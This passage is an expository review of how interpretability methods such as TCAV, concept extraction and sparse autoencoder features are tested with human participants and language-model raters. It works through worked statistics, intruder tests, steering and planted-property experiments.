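# Human-in-the-loop testing of causal explanations and concept-based interpretability methods

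## What is tested, and what people are asked to do

Interpretability methods are techniques for finding out why a machine-learning model produces its outputs. Many of them explain outputs in terms of concepts, which are properties people can recognise and name, such as "stripes" in a photograph or "rude staff" in a hotel review. Human-in-the-loop testing checks these explanations through experiments with people. Participants name what a concept picks out, predict what the model will do, change an input, or write altered inputs that researchers use to score an explanation.

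When a neural network classifies a photo as "zebra", an interpretability method might return the explanation that the concept "stripes" caused the label. This explanation contains two claims. The claim about meaning is that some pattern in the network's activations (the numbers its units compute on the way from pixels to label) corresponds to what a person would call stripes. The causal claim is that changing this pattern, with everything else held fixed, would change the "zebra" score.

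Either claim can be true when the other is false. Suppose the pattern does track stripes, and appears for tigers, deckchairs and barcodes, but the later layers give it no weight and the label comes from the grassland in the background. The meaning claim is then true and the causal claim false. Or suppose the pattern strongly affects the "zebra" score but responds to any high-contrast texture, including chain-link fences and newsprint, and a researcher named it "stripes" after looking at six zebra photos. The causal claim is then true, but the name is wrong, and anyone who relies on it will not expect the pattern to respond to a fence.

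### What counts as a causal explanation

Several authors who write about explaining AI models have taken their definition of explanation from the philosopher of science James Woodward. Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, quotes it in full. An explanation of why some variable Y has the value y consists of a generalisation that relates changes in another variable X to changes in Y, together with the statement that X in fact has the value x. It counts as minimally explanatory if:

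- the generalisation and the statements are at least approximately true;
- the generalisation gives y when an intervention sets X to x;
- some intervention would set X to a different value x′, and the generalisation correctly gives the different outcome y′ that would follow.

The same rule has to cover both what happened and an alternative that did not happen. Woodward (1997) describes such a rule as one that lets us answer "what if things had been different" questions.

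Buijsman uses the example of a window broken by a baseball to argue that an explanation should include a general rule. He argues that "Had the ball been slower, the window would have survived" works as an explanation only because the hearer fills in the missing rule, that glass breaks above a certain impact speed. "Had the Earth had a different mass, the window would have survived" can also be true, because with enough extra gravity the ball would drop before reaching the window, but it explains nothing to most people. Both sentences are bare counterfactuals, meaning that they leave out the rule. In model testing, "counterfactual" can mean either an altered input or the model's output for that input.

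An intervention is a change to X that overrides whatever normally sets X, affects Y only through X, and is statistically independent of Y's other causes. Real edits to photographs rarely meet these conditions. Swapping the zebra for a horse changes the stripes, but also the mane, the ears and probably the background. Painting the coat grey comes closer, but it also lowers the contrast of the whole picture and may leave smears unlike anything in the training photos. The review of Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives a drug trial as the familiar model of a good intervention. One group receives the drug and the other a placebo, and the experimenters keep all other circumstances as equal as they can.

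The reviewer also objects that the account is circular, because it defines causation in terms of interventions, and intervention is itself a causal notion. The reviewer thinks Woodward's reply succeeds if the theory is about how to test causal claims, but fails if it is about what they mean. Experiments on models need only the theory of testing, so the circularity matters little for them.

The explanations concern causes of the model's output, which need not be causes in nature. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, but Buijsman points out that for an algorithm that calculates heights from shadows, the shadow explains the output. Similarly, being a zebra causes an animal to have stripes, but in a classifier the stripes cause the label "zebra", if the explanation is right. *CHIME* (Biswas, Corti and colleagues, 2022) bases a method for explaining image classifiers on this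 account, using a causal graph (a diagram of which variables influence which) over concepts that crowd workers supply.

Researchers can also intervene on the internal states of a network, which they fully control. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab gives the toy example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, carries the third along separately, and then adds it to their sum. The network outputs 9 for 1, 3 and 5, and 15 for 4, 5 and 6. To test the hypothesis, researchers run the network on 1, 3 and 5 again, but overwrite the internal state that supposedly holds the partial sum (1 + 3 = 4) with its value from the other run (4 + 5 = 9). If the hypothesis is right, the output becomes 9 + 5 = 14. One such success is evidence for the hypothesis, and success on all inputs would establish it. If a state can take any value without changing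 the output, it plays no causal role, even if an observer can read a lot of information from it.

### Where the concepts come from

Saliency maps are older than concept-based explanations and are the most widespread alternative to them. A saliency map is a copy of the input picture in which the brightness of each pixel shows how strongly a small change to that pixel would change the class score. Each map covers only one picture, and it shows where the important pixels are but not which of their properties matters.

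In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed starting with a concept chosen by a person. An analyst collects examples of the concept, such as photos of striped things, along with random photos, and feeds both sets through the network. At a chosen layer, each photo becomes a list of activations, which is a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the striped points from the random ones. The concept vector, which they call a concept activation vector (CAV), is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing to the striped side. The photos need not come from the model's training data, and for one class 30 images per concept from a search engine were enough.

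The next step measures whether the class score responds to that direction. For an input x, write f(x) for its activations at the layer, h for the function that the rest of the network computes from those activations to the "zebra" score, and v for the concept vector, scaled to length one. The sensitivity of the score to the concept is the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

which is the rate at which the score rises as the activations move a tiny distance along v. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of the class's inputs for which S(x) is greater than zero.

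A made-up case with a two-unit layer shows the arithmetic. Let the stripes vector be v = (0.8, 0.6), and let four zebra photos have these gradients:

| Photo | Gradient of the "zebra" score | S(x) | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 | yes |
| B | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 | yes |
| C | (−1, 1) | −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2 | no |
| D | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.2 | yes |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Only the sign matters, so photo D counts as much as photo A even though its sensitivity is a fifth as large. The TCAV score is therefore the share of zebra photos for which stripes raise the class score, and it doesn't measure how much they raise it.

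Kim and colleagues warn that the procedure produces a vector from any set of images, even images with nothing in common. To guard against this, they repeat the training many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random photos each time, and keep the concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ from 0.5. At one layer of an image classifier, this test removed the concept "dotted", which had scored high for zebras.

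The test catches unstable vectors but not stable ones that are mislabeled. When Kim and colleagues trained a vector on pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the CEOs wore suits and ties. They reasonably present this as a sign that the vectors work and as a way to reveal biases in the example images. But it also means that a "CEO" vector partly represents menswear, so a high TCAV score for "CEO" could reflect either the CEOs or their clothing. There is also a causal gap, because the derivative describes the effect of an infinitesimal change to the activations, whereas people usually want to know what would happen if the stripes were gone.

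Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, add that the TCAV score shows only whether a concept is related to the prediction. People may find several mildly related concepts without having thought of the main one. The paper describes a completeness score for a whole set of concepts. The score is the best accuracy any classifier can reach from the concept scores alone, minus chance, divided by the model's own accuracy minus chance. If the model is right 90% of the time, chance is 10% and the concept scores alone allow 50%, completeness is 40/80, or 0.5. The paper warns that omitting one concept can lower the score from 1 to 0. This happens when a model outputs whether an odd number of its m binary inputs are switched on and the concepts are those m inputs, because without any one of them a classifier can do no better than guess.

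Other methods use an algorithm to extract concepts without labelled examples. Matrix factorisation approximates a table of activations as the product of two much smaller tables. Suppose the original table has 1,000 image patches as rows and 512 units as columns. One of the smaller tables might then have 10 rows of 512 numbers, where each row is an extracted concept, represented as a direction in activation space. The other table records how much of each concept every patch contains. The researcher chooses the number of concepts, and a different number gives different concepts.

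A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It turns each list of activations into a much longer list of feature values, perhaps 16,000 for a 512-unit layer, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds the original activations by adding up the active features, each of which contributes a fixed direction. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the use of many features at once. Researchers hope that the second penalty will make each feature stand for one recognisable thing.

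With both of these techniques the direction comes first and the name later, after someone has looked at the inputs that activate it most. Nothing in the mathematics guarantees that a name exists. (Concept bottleneck models avoid the search: their designers make the network predict a list of named concepts and compute the label from that list.)

### Four things an experiment can measure

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what causes the model's output. The direct test is to change the supposed cause and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

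Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people, whether or not it is faithful. Participants' ratings of explanations measure only plausibility. Kim and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and others in which networks with randomised weights produced saliency maps similar to those of the trained network, so a map can look sensible without reflecting anything the network has learned. Ratings are also a poor guide to usefulness. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) collected over 2,100 responses in user tests on text and tabular data. Users' ratings of explanations did not appear to predict how much the explanations helped them foresee the model's behaviour on altered inputs.

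Simulatability is how well someone who has the explanation can predict the model's outputs. It is closer to faithfulness than a rating is, but an explanation can do well on one and badly on the other. In the earlier example of the classifier that relies on grassland, a participant who believes the "stripes" explanation will predict its outputs very well on ordinary photos, because zebras in those photos mostly stand on grass. The predictions will fail only on photos such as a zebra on a beach or a brown horse in the savanna. Conversely, a complete list of the network's mathematical operations is perfectly faithful, but no one could use it to predict the outputs.

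Studies also test whether an extracted concept matches a human notion, which is the meaning claim from the zebra example. People look at the inputs that activate the concept, and it passes if each person sees one idea in them and they all see the same idea. A concept can pass this test perfectly and still have no effect on the output.

### The simulation tasks, and what a percentage means

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gave the field its standard tasks. It distinguishes evaluation with real users on a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, from cheaper evaluation with lay people on a simplified task, and from evaluation without people. For the simplified setting, it proposes asking people which of two explanations is better, as well as two kinds of simulation.

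In forward simulation, a participant receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, "regardless of the true output". If the model mistakes a zebra for a horse, the right answer is "horse". In counterfactual simulation, the participant also receives the model's output and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different, specified output.

Later experiments often use a variant of the counterfactual task. In Hase and Bansal's version, participants see an explanation of the original input, then predict the output for a version the experimenters have altered. In the forward task, Hase and Bansal also keep the explained examples separate from the test inputs, which is sensible because an explanation of a test input can reveal the answer.

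Both tasks produce a percentage of correct predictions, which has to be compared with what participants would have scored without the explanation. The lower reference point is chance. Kim and colleagues showed saliency maps to 50 crowd workers, who rated how important the picture and a caption printed on it were to the model. The workers identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Fifty workers doing six tasks each made at most 300 judgements, which gives a sampling error of about three percentage points, so the result is indistinguishable from guessing.

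Chance performance can be higher than one divided by the number of options. If a classifier labels 80% of reviews positive, a participant predicting its labels can score 80% by always answering "positive". Similarly, if most edits in a counterfactual task leave the model's output unchanged, a participant can score well by always answering "no change".

The other reference point is a control condition, in which a group does the same task with no explanation or a simpler one. People already know a lot about zebras and hotel reviews, and a control group shows how well they do with that knowledge alone, which might otherwise be mistaken for a benefit of the explanation. Buijsman reports a study by van der Waa and colleagues (2021) of a system that advised on insulin doses. Participants who saw two counterfactual cases for each decision did no better than participants with no explanation, either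 at identifying the deciding factor or at predicting its advice. Participants who received a rule were significantly better at identifying the factor, but no better at predicting the advice.

Papers can also report comparisons that nobody ran. Yeh and colleagues write that users in the caption experiment were almost always right when they had TCAV scores instead of saliency maps. The original paper describes no such group of users. It compares the computed TCAV scores with the ground truth, which doesn't show that people read the scores correctly.

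Some recent studies use each participant as their own control. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and the altered question, and predicts the new answer. The predictor then sees the explanation and predicts again. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also uses two phases, a deliberate change from an earlier study that ran the task only once, with explanations. This design removes differences between people from the comparison, but the second prediction also benefits from a second look at the same question. Measuring that benefit would require a group that answers twice without any explanation.

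### What a person adds, and what a person cannot know

An automatic metric needs a formal stand-in for understanding, such as the number of features in an explanation or the depth of a decision tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such stand-ins most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them. Automation is often better for testing the causal claim, because a program can blank out highlighted pixels in 10,000 images and record each drop in the score. But it can't determine whether forty image patches show the same thing, or what that thing is. A language model can propose a name, but whether the name fits depends on what people mean by it.

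People also think of causes that nobody had listed. Buijsman mentions a classifier whose saliency maps kept highlighting fingers in photos of a tench. Anglers prize this fish, so the photos almost always show it in someone's hands. Recognizing this requires some knowledge of fishing. It then takes an experiment, such as editing out the hands, to find out how much the fingers affect the classifier.

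Participants have no access to the ground truth about a model, so their agreement with an explanation, even if they are all experts and unanimous, is evidence only that it is plausible. Establishing the ground truth requires running the model on altered inputs, intervening on its internal states, or training it so that the experimenters know in advance what it relies on. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the TCAV score was high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade. Anyone who scored explanations by their agreement with medical knowledge would have marked this one wrong. But the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, as one would expect if it relied on those aneurysms, and the doctor whom the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give them less importance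 at grade 1.

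## Do people see one idea in an extracted concept? Intruder, naming and rating tests

Concepts that an algorithm extracts without labels may not match any idea people have. To test this, researchers show participants inputs that activate a concept and ask them to find an example that doesn't belong, name what the examples share, or rate how clear the concept is.

### The intruder test

The intruder test comes from research on topic models, algorithms that sort the vocabulary of a large collection of documents into "topics", or sets of words that tend to occur together. The topics come without names, and some are statistical accidents. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes how Chang and colleagues (2009) showed people words from one topic mixed with a word that didn't belong, and asked them to find it. This is easy in "striker, referee,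 butter, league, goalkeeper", but a participant can only guess in "striker, Tuesday, butter, walnut, seven". The success rate therefore measures how coherent the topic is without anyone having to say what it is about.

Doshi-Velez and Kim count the intruder test as a kind of forward simulation, because the participant distinguishes the model's true output from a corrupted version. That description fits topic models, whose output is the word list, but fits classifiers less well. Someone who finds the intruder among image patches has worked out which patches activate a concept inside the network, but has not predicted the classifier's label.

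Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, applied the test to image classifiers, using concepts found by a method called ACE. ACE cuts the photos of one class into segments and groups the segments that produce similar activations in the network, and each group is a concept. They ran ACE on 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos.

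Suppose ACE has grouped wheel segments from photos of police vans. A participant sees several of these and one segment from another group, perhaps a window, in random order, and picks the one that doesn't belong. With six pictures, someone who sees no pattern has a one in six chance of being right. Ghorbani and colleagues used the first four questions as practice and discarded the answers. They conclude from the remaining answers that ACE's segments are coherent, even though a discovered concept is only a set of image segments.

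A second experiment examined what the concepts mean to people. Thirty participants saw two sets of four segments, one from a single concept and the other selected at random from photos of the same class. They chose the set that belonged together, then gave a word for it. The choice tests coherence again, and the word tests whether everyone sees the same idea, which the intruder test does not test. For example, all thirty could pick a set of wheels, but some might type "wheel" and others "black" or "round".

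However, naming may be too strict a requirement. Paulo and Belrose question the assumption that an interpretable feature must be describable in a few words. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell intuitively which examples activate it. People can recognise many visual patterns, such as a particular kind of curve, even though they would describe them differently.

The difficulty of a trial depends on where the intruder comes from. A patch of sky among wheels is much easier to find than a hubcap among tyres. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) took the intruder from another concept of the same class, so that participants could not succeed just by noticing that one patch came from a different kind of photo. CRAFT extracts concepts by matrix factorisation and then splits broad concepts into narrower sub-concepts. To test whether the splitting helps, Fel and colleagues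 had 73 participants look for 15 intruders among concepts and 15 among sub-concepts. Every participant did both, so a difference between the conditions could not be due to one having more able participants.

### Intruders among sparse autoencoder features

Paulo and Belrose applied the test to sparse autoencoders trained on SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. In each trial, a person sees five snippets of text, each 32 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Four activate the feature being tested, and the fifth, the intruder, activates only other features. Highlighting marks the tokens on which the feature is active. The intruder has none, so the software highlights about the same number of its tokens at random. All four activating snippets come from the same tenth of the feature's range of activation strengths. Trials cover every tenth, whereas tests that use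 only a feature's strongest examples leave out most of the range.

Across 56 features, people found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. For the strongest tenth of activations, they found it 78% of the time. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%, which is close to guessing.

The human raters were Paulo and Belrose themselves, who knew how the trials worked. The random highlighting could also have helped them, because a highlight on a stray comma looks arbitrary, and someone can pick that snippet without working out what the other four have in common. Each feature had only 10 to 20 trials on average. For a feature with a true score of 65%, 15 trials give a sampling error of about 12 percentage points, so the overall average is much more reliable than the score of any one feature. The two raters did agree well, with a correlation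 of 0.87 between their scores on a smaller set of 40 features.

Other studies give participants a description of the feature and test whether it helps. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), which presents a method for writing such descriptions, annotators read a description and two texts. One text strongly activated the feature, and the other was similar in meaning but didn't activate it. Three annotators judged 50 features each and picked the activating text for 43.67 of them on average, or 87%.

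That looks far better than 65%, but guessing alone gives 50% when there are two options. A common correction assumes that people either know the answer or guess at random:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

This gives (0.65 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.56 for the five-snippet test and (0.87 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.74 for the two-text test. The gap shrinks from 22 points to 18. The corrected scores still measure different things, because SAEExplainer's annotators had a description and faced a wrong option chosen to resemble the right one. An annotator could choose wrongly because the description was poor, even if the feature was coherent.

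### Ratings of image and text features

A rating takes only a few seconds, so researchers can test many more features. But ratings have no right answer, so researchers can't mark generous ratings as errors.

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used ratings to test an image classifier with sparse autoencoder features built into it. The classifier computes each class score as an exact sum of contributions from these features alone. In one example, a feature for the colour yellow supplies 4.3% of the score for "school bus". This design largely establishes the causal claim that the features determine the score, so the user study tested whether people see one idea in each feature.

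Each of 38 volunteers rated 46 collections of photos from 1 to 5 on how interpretable and consistent the concept in each one was. A collection held the ten photos that most activated either one autoencoder feature or, for comparison, one channel of the same kind of network without an autoencoder. The volunteers rated the autoencoder features far more interpretable than the channels, in both early and late layers. The study did not test rival extraction methods such as CRAFT, so it does not show how autoencoder features compare with concepts from those methods.

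The study also tested how highlighting affects the volunteers' ratings. For every autoencoder feature, one group saw the ten photos with the responsible pixels highlighted and another group saw the plain photos. Highlighting can rule out an interpretation. For example, ten photos with large black areas suggest the concept "black", but if the highlighting covers only part of each black area, the feature can't be responding to black alone. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report that highlighting raised the ratings of early-layer features by about half a point on average, and the rating of a feature for upward-facing curves by 2.5 points.

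These gains are probably overestimates. The plotted comparison covers only features that had averaged 2.5 or less without highlighting. With 38 people spread over ten groups, each average comes from about four ratings, so some of the low averages will be due to chance. A new group would tend to rate those features higher even if it saw the same photos. The curves feature is also one of four that the paper shows because they gained the most. A comparison over all 200 features would avoid both problems.

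*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compared the interpretability of sparse autoencoder features and raw neurons at each layer of vision transformers, which are networks that process an image as a grid of patches. Raters looked at 640 visualisations per layer without knowing which showed features and which showed neurons. They judged whether each was interpretable, answering "yes" (1 point), "maybe" (0.5) or "no" (0), and added a short explanation. The researchers rated the visualisations first. Because they might see patterns that others would not, 16 people from outside the field then did the same task. Both groups rated the features above the neurons in every layer.

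Early and late layers scored higher than middle ones. Early features tend to respond to colours and lines, and late ones to objects and their parts. The researchers found middle-layer features for the narrow space between two objects and for vanishing points. Each is a single idea, but takes effort to see. A low rating can therefore mean either that a feature has no single meaning or that its meaning is hard to spot in a few seconds. Intruder tests have the same problem, and longer viewing times would help with both kinds of test.

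Some rating questions require knowledge that participants don't have. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) recruited 42 people online to find intruders among four highlighted pieces of text and to rate concepts for consistency, clarity, comprehensibility and relevance to the task. Raters can judge relevance to the task as people understand it, but not whether the model uses the concept to do the task. The raters also saw a summary of each concept next to its three strongest examples. A good summary can make three loosely related examples look like one idea, so the intruder results are the safer measure of coherence.

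### Features that miss examples of their own idea

All these tests start from inputs that activate the feature. They show whether those inputs belong together, but not whether the feature also responds to other inputs that express the same idea. Suppose a collection contains 100 hotel reviews that complain about rude staff, and a feature activates on only 10 of them. Participants who see four of those 10 will find the intruder and name the feature "rude staff". But anyone who uses the feature to count such complaints will miss the other 90. An intruder test could reveal this only if one of the 90 happened to be the intruder, which is very unlikely in a large collection of texts.

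In the vision-transformer study, for example, one early feature detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lines up with the grid of patches. It doesn't activate when the same corner falls across several patches. Its strongest examples all show corners, with no sign of this exception.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how common such gaps are. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to its activating examples. (This is unrelated to the sensitivity S(x) in the TCAV score.) For each feature, they collected 15 activating texts and had a language model write ten new texts like them. The feature's sensitivity score was the share of new texts that activated it. They gave the language model no description of the feature, because descriptions are often too general, and it proves little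 if a feature doesn't activate on a text that fits a bad description.

They applied this to an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 randomly chosen features, 2,061 activated often enough and still activated reliably after the researchers shortened their example texts. Of these, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on an automatic interpretability test. Yet 82 of the 1,347, about 6%, activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 activated on a fifth or fewer.

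The obvious objection is that the language model may have written bad imitations. To check this, annotators compared 102 texts with examples that activated the feature in question, without knowing where each text came from:

| Origin of the text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written for this feature, but did not activate it | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples, one text "unrelated" |
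| Real text that activated the feature | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| Written for a different feature | 16 | all "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

With only 24 real texts, the difference between 83% and 79% is well within sampling error. The annotators also rejected all the texts written for other features, so they weren't just approving everything. These results are good evidence that most of the missed texts express the idea that people see in the examples. The 6% figure is less reliable as an estimate for autoencoders in general, because the filters removed four fifths of the features, and Tian and colleagues suspect that the remaining ones are simpler than average.

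One known cause of such gaps is feature absorption. An autoencoder may learn both a general feature for mathematics and a special one for algebra. Both should activate on a text about algebra, but training penalises the number of active features, and the autoencoder can reduce this penalty by activating only the algebra feature and using it to represent the mathematical content too. The general feature then covers all of mathematics except algebra. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature for words that start with S, which fails to activate on "short" and "small" because these words have features of their own. More features create more opportunities for absorption, which fits Tian and colleagues' further finding that wider autoencoders have lower average sensitivity.

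### Annotated concepts in place of raters

If people have already labelled every image with the concepts it contains, researchers can look for missed examples directly. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of image features that uses such labels, so it needs no new participants.

Its first part matches features to labels. For a label such as "striped belly", the program compares the images that have the label with the images that activate each feature. It measures the overlap with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of activating images that have the label) and recall (the share of labelled images that activate the feature):

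F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In an invented example, 100 bird photos are labeled "striped belly". Feature A activates on 40 photos, 36 of which have that label. Its precision is 0.90, its recall is 0.36, and its F1 score is 0.51. An intruder test would mainly reflect the high precision, whereas the F1 score is also lowered by the 64 labeled photos the feature misses.

Autoencoders often split one concept across several features, so the program looks for another feature that detects photos the first one missed. Say feature B activates on 50 other photos, 45 of them with striped bellies. If activation of either feature counts as a detection, the pair finds 81 of the 100 photos with a precision of 0.90, and the F1 score rises to 0.85. The program keeps adding features until the score stops improving. A large autoencoder has more candidate features and will match better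 by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score that an untrained autoencoder gets from the same procedure.

A match can still be misleading. If most birds with striped bellies in the collection sit on reeds, a feature for reeds will match the label "striped belly". The second part of the test therefore uses two sets of synthetic image pairs, synCUB and synCOCO, in which the two images differ in only one respect. In a synCUB pair, the same bird might have a plain belly in the first picture and a striped belly in the second. Features matched to "striped" should then switch on in the second picture, and those matched to "plain" should switch off. A feature for reeds would do neither, since the reeds are the same in both. The score for this part, TAPAScore, measures how consistently the matched features respond in the right direction.

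This is an intervention in the sense of the previous section, to the extent that the image generator changes nothing else. It tests what causes the feature to activate but not whether the feature affects the model's output.

The two parts lead to different conclusions about how many features an autoencoder should have. Larger autoencoders match the labels better, but their matched features tend to respond less correctly when an attribute changes. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes as the best compromise. These findings and Tian and colleagues' result for text are reasons to doubt that a larger autoencoder is automatically easier to interpret.

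They also ran a basic check of whether each metric they evaluated gave a trained autoencoder a higher score than one with random weights, as a useful metric should. Only their matching score and TAPAScore passed reliably.

The approach is limited to a fixed list of concepts. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared their features with an existing set of hand-drawn annotations of object parts and found consistent features that the annotations didn't cover, including one for the masts of ships and one for the white stripe on a dog's face. A test based on labels gives such features no credit, even if they are clear to anyone who looks at the photos.

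### Language models as raters

Testing a million features on human participants is impractical, so most large evaluations use language models as raters. Usually, one model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a short description of it. Another model reads the description and predicts which of a batch of new texts will activate the feature. The feature's score is the share of correct predictions. Tian and colleagues' interpretability scores come from this kind of test.

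The best check is to give people and models the same task. Paulo and Belrose had Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, do their intruder test on the same 56 features as people. The model's ranking of the features by score correlated with the human ranking at 0.85. The two people agreed with each other about as closely, though that comparison used fewer trials. People mostly scored higher than the model. Paulo and Belrose find this reassuring because they would worry if the model succeeded by using patterns too convoluted for people to see. Tian and colleagues also noticed automatic scores that were too low. Features with high sensitivity but a low automatic score usually looked interpretable on inspection.

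The choice of model matters, since Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, found the intruder only 27% of the time. Paulo and Belrose also tried a method that takes less compute, using a small text-embedding model to measure how similar the activating texts are to one another. Its scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.48.

Jin and colleagues propose a training method that reduces feature absorption, and they use GPT-5-mini to judge interpretability. To validate the judge, three annotators repeated the whole procedure by hand for 30 features. For each feature, they read the activating texts, wrote a description, and predicted whether the feature would activate on each of 15 new texts, for a total of 450 predictions per annotator. On average, 97.3% of their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's.

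A raw agreement rate like this can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Imagine two raters who pay no attention to the texts and each answer "inactive" at random 90% of the time. Out of 100 texts, they would on average answer as follows:

| | Rater B: inactive | Rater B: active |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: inactive | 81 | 9 |
| Rater A: active | 9 | 1 |

They agree on 81 + 1 = 82 texts without reading any of them. An agreement of 82% would therefore be no better than chance, so 97.3% has to be judged against 82% rather than zero. The same correction as for guessing gives (0.973 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.85. Statisticians call the result Cohen's kappa when they apply this correction to raters.

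The 90% is an assumption. In the sample batch that Jin and colleagues print, about a third of the texts fit the description. If that share is typical, two inattentive raters would agree on 56% of the texts, and kappa would be 0.94. On either assumption, GPT-5-mini agrees with people far more often than it would by chance.

The model's scores for whole features are less dependable. For each annotator, Jin and colleagues correlated the person's feature scores with the model's. The correlations were 0.63, 0.74 and 0.86, averaging 0.74. They can be this low despite 97.3% agreement because the feature scores lie so close together. Most of the autoencoders in the paper average about 92%, or roughly 14 correct predictions out of 15. One different answer moves a feature's score by almost seven percentage points, and the average annotator differed from the model on about 12 answers across the 30 features,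 which is enough to reorder features that nearly all score 13, 14 or 15.

So the judge can separate clear features from meaningless ones, but it can't rank the clear ones finely. The same is true of autoencoders. Jin and colleagues' method scored 92.4% and the version without it 92.1%, while repeated training runs of a single method varied by up to about one point. When discussing these scores, they write that their method does not significantly affect interpretability, and the evidence supports that. But their abstract says the method enhances interpretability, which these scores don't show.

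Automatic scores for image features can also correlate with people's ratings. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues score a feature by how similar its highlighted regions are to one another, as measured by another vision network, DINOv2. They compared the resulting ranking of late-layer features with the ratings of each of 38 volunteers. The correlation was positive for all 38 and above 0.7 for 20 of them.

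### Whether readable features are also causally useful

A feature can pass every test so far without affecting what the model does, and the reverse also happens. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted features from their classifier in order of contribution and found that at early layers, removing only a few caused a sharp drop in accuracy. These features were active on every image. They suspect that the features encode the average activation, which the network needs for any image. A participant who looked for a shared idea in the photos that activate these features would probably find none.

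Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, looked for a general relationship between the two properties. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity, and gave each an interpretability score from a language-model judge. They then measured how well the features could steer the model. Steering is an intervention on internal states: while the model writes, the researchers push its activations x along the feature's direction v,

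x′ = x + α · m · v

where m sets the scale, for instance the feature's maximum activation, and α controls the strength. If the feature stands for cake, the model should start to write about cake.

Another language-model judge rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and whether it was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. If any rating is zero, the score is zero, as it is for a model that repeats "cake" endlessly.

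Across all pairs of autoencoders, the rank correlation between interpretability and steering (Kendall's tau) was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable autoencoder in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders, at 0.54. Among those with many active features, it was slightly negative but not distinguishable from zero.

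Wang and colleagues suspected that features with little effect on the output were obscuring the relationship between interpretability and steering. They amplified one feature at a time, measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed, and kept the features with the largest changes. Steering scores improved by 52.52% on average over the best earlier selection method, but the correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective steering features. That conclusion may be too strong because, in their outline of the procedure, this second comparison uses how much each autoencoder gained from the selection, not how well it steered afterwards. An autoencoder that already steered well has less room to improve, so a real link between interpretability and steering could disappear from this comparison.

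Both scores in this study come from language models, and interpretability scores of this kind separate good autoencoders only roughly. Such noise weakens any correlation, so the true relationship could be somewhat stronger than 0.298. But we shouldn't expect a very strong one, because the interpretability score depends on which texts activate a feature, while the steering score depends on what later layers do with its direction. When Wang and colleagues amplified individual features, the model's next-token probabilities hardly changed for a large share of them.

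## Finding a property planted in the model

To test whether people can use an explanation to tell what a network relies on, experimenters must know the correct answer. One way to know it is to plant a property in the training data that predicts the label, for instance by printing a word on every photo. The experimenters train a network on this data and confirm that it uses the property. They then show participants an explanation and ask what the network relies on.

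Confirming that the network uses the planted property matters because a network may ignore a property that would have helped it. This happened in the caption experiment, where crowd workers judging saliency maps scored 52%.

### Captions printed on photos

Kim and colleagues took photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and printed a word at the bottom of each. They trained four networks, each with a different amount of noise in the captions. At 0% noise, every cab had the word "cab" under it. At 30% noise, each photo had a 30% chance of getting a random word such as "rabbit" instead, and at 100% noise all the captions were random. They then tested each network on photos without captions, because a network that relied on the captions would do badly on them.

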